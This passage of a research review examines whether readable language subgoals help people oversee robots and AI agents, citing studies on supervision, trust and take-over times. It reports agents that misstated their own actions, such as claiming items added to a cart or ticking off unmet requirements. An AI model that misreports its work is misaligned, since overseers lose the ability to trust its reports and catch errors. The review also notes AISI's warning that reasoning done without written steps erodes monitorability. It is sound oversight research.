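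| Tasks | Ten tasks in one scene | 1,509 episodes from four groups of tasks, with changes such as new lighting or extra objects |
| Instruction | Wrong | Right |
| Main improvement in the text | Which object to act on | Whether the robot is holding something, and what to do next |
| Success with the original text | 11.5% | 78.9% |
| Success with the better text | 59.3% | 78.3% |

A likely explanation is that text matters most when nothing else identifies the goal. Karnik and colleagues' robot always had the right instruction, and it could see its own gripper. This is an inference from comparing the two studies, because no one has run both tests under the same conditions.

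Some of Trinh and colleagues' other results support it. When the instruction was right but the reasoning named the wrong objects, success fell by 19.3 points in LIBERO-Goal but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points in the other three groups of tasks. In two of those groups, nearly every scene has just one task, so the image alone is almost enough to identify it. In the third, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, and the instruction only specifies which of two identical bowls to use.

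But the LIBERO-Goal result also goes against the strictest form of the explanation. The right instruction identified the goal, yet wrong reasoning still lowered the robot's score by 19.3 points. A second source for the goal therefore reduces the text's influence but doesn't remove it.

Karnik and colleagues ran a similar test, also with the right instruction, and found no loss. Over 100 episodes, the robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 87% with the wrong objects in it, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. All these differences could be due to chance. If the episodes were spread evenly over the four groups, Trinh and colleagues' figures would predict a loss of about 8 points from naming the wrong objects. Karnik and colleagues' result is uncertain enough to allow a loss of up to 5 points. The mix of tasks therefore explains much of the disagreement, but perhaps not all of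 it. The two teams also changed the text in different ways and used different versions of the scenes.

A better test would use LIBERO-Goal throughout and compare all nine combinations of right, wrong or missing reasoning with a right, wrong or missing instruction. If the explanation is correct, the reasoning should matter most when the instruction is missing.

In the driving results, text had no effect when a stopped car filled Alpamayo's lane, as the explanation predicts. But new text about the yellow arrow still changed the path, even though the arrow was also visible to the cameras. This suggests that information in the image makes the text redundant only if the controller can use that information by itself.

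### Reasoning that language models don't write down

Language models can also work out an answer without writing the steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. According to AISI figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed problems of about 6 minutes at most. A planner built on a more capable model may therefore need its written reasoning less, and the text could leave out more of what led to a subgoal.

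## Do readable subgoals help people catch mistakes?

A subgoal can keep its ordinary meaning, control what the robot does, and still be wrong. Suppose a robot clearing a table displays "put the bowl in the trash". A supervisor has to understand which bowl the sentence refers to, judge that it doesn't belong in the trash, stop the robot before it lets go, and give it a command that works.

Researchers have mostly studied these four jobs separately, and rarely with language subgoals. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, lists 20 hierarchical methods as "inherently understandable", including Jiang and colleagues' agent with sentences and Beyret and colleagues' agent with the green dot. Saulières bases this label on the form of a method's policy, so it doesn't mean anyone tested the method on readers. Most of the evidence about readers comes from language-model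 assistants, video games and automated cars.

### People trusted flawed plans as often as correct ones

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people supervise an assistant built on GPT-3.5. For simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, the assistant wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out one step at a time. About half the participants could edit the plan, and about half could approve, correct or replace each action. The researchers chose three tasks with correct plans and three with flawed ones.

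Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. The participants who couldn't edit plans all judged the same ones, so their answers are the easiest to compare. On average, 13% of them distrusted a plan, whether it was flawed or correct. Their distrust therefore didn't help identify the flawed plans, even though those plans were for the tasks that people in a pilot study had found riskier.

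Trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake, since the assistant still completed the credit card task 78% of the time when nobody intervened. People misjudged the plan most clearly in a currency task, where it never worked. The customer wanted two exchanges, and the plan put both into one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it left out one of the exchanges. The tutorial had explained this rule, but at least 80% of people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it. To spot the flaw, they had to read the plan and also remember how the assistant would execute it.

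Some of the people who could edit the plan fixed the error before it happened by splitting the step, which raised success on this task from 0% to between 10% and 13%. But editing also spoiled good plans, and success on a task about setting alarms fell from about 92% to 78%. Across all six tasks, average success was between 47% and 56% in every group, and editing made no consistent difference.

People could also miss a mistake in execution when the plan was correct. For a trip to Japan, the assistant had a good plan but usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded 3% to 6% of the time on its own, and 22% to 23% when people checked each action. Everyone in the experiment by He and colleagues saw the plans, so the results don't show whether people would have done worse without them.

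### What a visible plan adds

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, compared people who saw explanations of a computer-controlled partner's decisions with people who didn't. Each person built a house in Minecraft while the partner gathered and crafted materials. The screen showed either no explanation, a short phrase stating the partner's current choice, or the full decision tree behind that choice. The short phrase closely resembles a language subgoal.

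In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted the game to ask what was happening, how the partner made its decisions and what it would do next. The explanations improved answers about the partner's decisions and next actions, but not about what was happening, which people could already see on the partner's screen.

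In the second experiment, people played with the partner. Novices did better with explanations, although the more detailed kind could overload them. Experts did worse with explanations, and Paleja and colleagues conclude that reading them took more of the experts' attention than it was worth. The partner followed hand-written rules and the display reported them accurately, so participants never had to catch a misleading explanation.

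Military research is more favourable. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) describes tests in which people worked with a ground robot or with an agent that managed a team of robotic vehicles. It reports that as the displays revealed more about the agent, team performance rose and people's trust better matched how much the agent deserved. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, add that these benefits need not come with a higher workload. Such displays can show more than the agent's next step, such as its uncertainty, so the results support transparency in general more than subgoals in particular.

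Readable subgoals also let people correct a robot without steering its motors, as the expert did in the four-room grid. In *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested whether such corrections work in the cooking game Overcooked. Their agent uses a large language model to interpret commands, a smaller one to choose jobs such as "chop lettuce", and a script to carry them out.

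The researchers wrote 30 test commands and counted a command as successful if it worked within a minute in at least three of five attempts. The agent succeeded on all ten that specified a quantity, nine of ten hints such as "Alice Soup is about to timeout!", and seven of ten that relied on an earlier command, such as "Chop 1 more." A supervisor of such an agent may not need to word commands precisely.

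Sixty volunteers then played with this agent and two simpler versions. They scored about 50% more points with the full agent, and more of them preferred it for how well its chat matched its actions. But the full agent was also much faster, and no version hid the text, so the study can't separate the effect of reading the text from the effect of speed. The full agent was a good partner, but the scores don't measure whether people caught its mistakes.

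A subgoal such as "pick up the cup" gives only the robot's action, which may not be enough for people to choose a remedy when the action fails. In *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), non-experts who saw a robot fail to pick up or place an object chose the right remedy more often when an explanation gave the context of the failure than when it was based only on the action.

### When the text reassures people wrongly

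A supervisor who reads the text may pay less attention to what the agent does. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes an agent that added a medium latte to a basket but wrote that it had added a large one. Most participants in the study relied mainly on the agent's written reasoning.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which involved Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that lists its plan and actions. A participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed this, but the cart held only two.

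Their second study had 12 people judge finished answers using three kinds of summary. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited explanation, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The flowchart, which did worst, is the most like a sequence of subgoals. The tasks differed between the summaries, though, which may explain some of the gap. Half of the participants accepted a wrong answer at least once because the steps seemed reasonable.

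The third study balanced the tasks and added the checklist to the full log. Another 12 people judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, not a meaningful difference. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed, because the agent could tick off a requirement it had not met.

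Confidence was just as poor a guide for the 36 programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). A coding agent wrote short functions for them, some with a mistake that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. The programmers found and fixed 28 of the 71 mistakes. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

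Their attention also seemed to fade quickly. Right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, they caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. A drop would fit the older research that Dissanayake and colleagues review, in which people monitored reliable automation less closely. A related problem is that people who only supervise get less of the practice they need to step in, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called one of the "ironies of automation."

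A planner that is right 95% of the time shows its supervisor 19 good subgoals for every bad one. Better planners will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch because they are rarer. Feedback might help supervisors catch more of them. The programmers caught 28% of hidden mistakes in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work, although practice could also explain the improvement.

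### How quickly can a person step in?

A robot's supervisor may have only seconds to find a mistake, rather than the minutes the programmers had. The best data on fast interventions come from automated driving, where a person sometimes has to take back control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) analysed 129 studies. Average take-over times range from 0.87 seconds, for braking at a bright red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, when drivers had a 60-second countdown. An earlier review cited in the paper put the overall average at about 3 seconds.

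Drivers reacted sooner in urgent situations and when the car warned them with sound or vibration, and later when they were looking at something else or the warning was only visual. A written subgoal is also a visual signal, and it looks much the same whether it is right or wrong. According to another review cited by Zhang and colleagues, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. A robot's subgoal lasts about that long if it changes every four to eight seconds.

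Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that these are averages, and that some drivers in the same studies could have taken much longer. The analysis also measured how soon people acted, not how well. A driver can brake, while a supervisor who wants the robot to continue has to come up with a better command.

A rough calculation shows what this means for someone who supervises several robots. The numbers are assumptions, chosen to be easy to check:

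- Each robot displays a new subgoal every 6 seconds.
- The supervisor needs 2 seconds to read a subgoal and compare it with the camera image, and 1 second to press a stop button. Together, this matches the 3-second average for drivers.
- A wrong subgoal causes harm 5 seconds after it appears.
- The supervisor checks the robots in a fixed order and recognises every wrong subgoal.

With N robots, a full round takes 2N seconds, so a new subgoal waits between 0 and 2N seconds to be read. To prevent harm, the supervisor has to start reading within 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 seconds. The chance of that is 2/(2N), or 1/N. If the wait is longer than 6 seconds, the next subgoal replaces this one before anyone reads it.

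| Robots | Time for one round | Wrong subgoals stopped in time | Subgoals nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 s | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 4 s | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 6 s | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 8 s | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 12 s | 17% | 50% |

Perfect judgment is a generous assumption. A supervisor who recognised only 39% of wrong subgoals, as the programmers did with faulty code, would stop 39% of them in time with one robot and 13% with three.

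The table also leaves out the time it takes to write corrections. Three robots produce 30 subgoals a minute, which take a full minute to read. If one in 20 is wrong and a replacement takes 10 seconds to write, corrections add 15 seconds of work per minute. Even a single robot has to wait for a correction, because the replacement takes longer to write than the subgoal lasts. Chen and colleagues' robot also waited while a person typed.

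The agent's own delay adds to this. Liu and colleagues' cooking agent took about 1 second to choose a new job after a command, while a version in which the large model made these choices took about 4 seconds.

Showing plans further ahead would help a lot. If each robot displayed its next subgoal 6 seconds before starting it, the supervisor would have 8 seconds to begin reading instead of 2. With three robots, the longest wait is 6 seconds, so the supervisor could stop every wrong subgoal in time. This works only if the robot sticks to the plan and the supervisor recognises the mistake. In the study by He and colleagues, participants could read the whole plan before it was carried out, and most still trusted the plan that always failed.

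Another option is to use alerts, so the supervisor doesn't have to read everything. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people supervise a four-legged robot through a map, responding to alerts while also checking the objects it has identified. But a planner that confidently chooses the wrong bowl may not raise an alert.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people catch more of an agent's mistakes with language subgoals than with another subgoal format. The studies above each cover part of what a supervisor does:

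| | Understanding the agent | Judging whether it is right | Acting in time | Giving a command that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Not separately | Yes, for plans and results | No, the assistant waited for approval | Partly, through edits and replaced actions |
| Paleja and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No, players couldn't send commands |
| Liu and colleagues | No | No | Only the agent's speed | Yes, but with the researchers' commands |
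| *Explainable AI for System Failures* | Yes, for the cause of a failure | No, people knew it had failed | No | Partly, through the choice of a remedy |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Not separately | Yes, for finished answers | Time taken, but with no harm to prevent | No |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Not separately | Yes, for finished code | Time taken, but with no harm to prevent | Partly, people could fix code or ask the agent to |
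| Zhang and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No, drivers braked, steered or pressed a button |

A direct test could use recordings of one robot clearing a table, so that everyone sees the same movements and mistakes. One group would see only the camera image. The other groups would also see the current subgoal as a sentence, a short code, or a dot on the target like the one Beyret and colleagues used.

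An experiment on readable subgoals should include mistakes by both the planner and the controller. The planner might write "put the bowl in the trash" when the bowl belongs with the dishes, or the controller might grasp the cream cheese while the text says "pick up the soup". Readable subgoals would probably help people catch the planner's mistakes, because the text can reveal the problem before the arm has moved far. They could make the controller's mistakes harder to catch, because the text looks right and draws attention away from the gripper. Testing only planner mistakes would therefore overstate how much readable subgoals help.

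Participants would press a button to stop the robot. The researchers would record how many mistakes participants caught, how often they stopped the robot unnecessarily, and whether they acted before harm occurred. False alarms matter because a participant who always stopped the robot would catch every mistake. The recording would occasionally pause, and participants would say what the robot was about to do, as in the Minecraft experiment.

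Testing corrections requires a live robot. One group would type a new sentence, another would move the dot, and the researchers would check whether the robot then did what each person wanted. The best format for spotting a mistake may not be the best for fixing it. Chen and colleagues' robot, for example, handled unfamiliar objects better when a person pointed to a position in the image than when they named the object.

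The experiment would have to be larger than the 12-person studies of Magentic-UI. To detect an improvement from 60% to 75% of mistakes caught, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, it would need about 150 mistakes per display. With a new subgoal every 6 seconds, a person sees 600 subgoals in an hour. If one in 60 is wrong, that person sees ten mistakes, so each display needs at least 15 people. In practice it would need more, because people differ in how many mistakes they catch. With mistakes this rare, the experiment could also measure whether attention fades over the hour. Each group should include both newcomers and people who know the robot well, since explanations helped novices in Minecraft but made experts worse.
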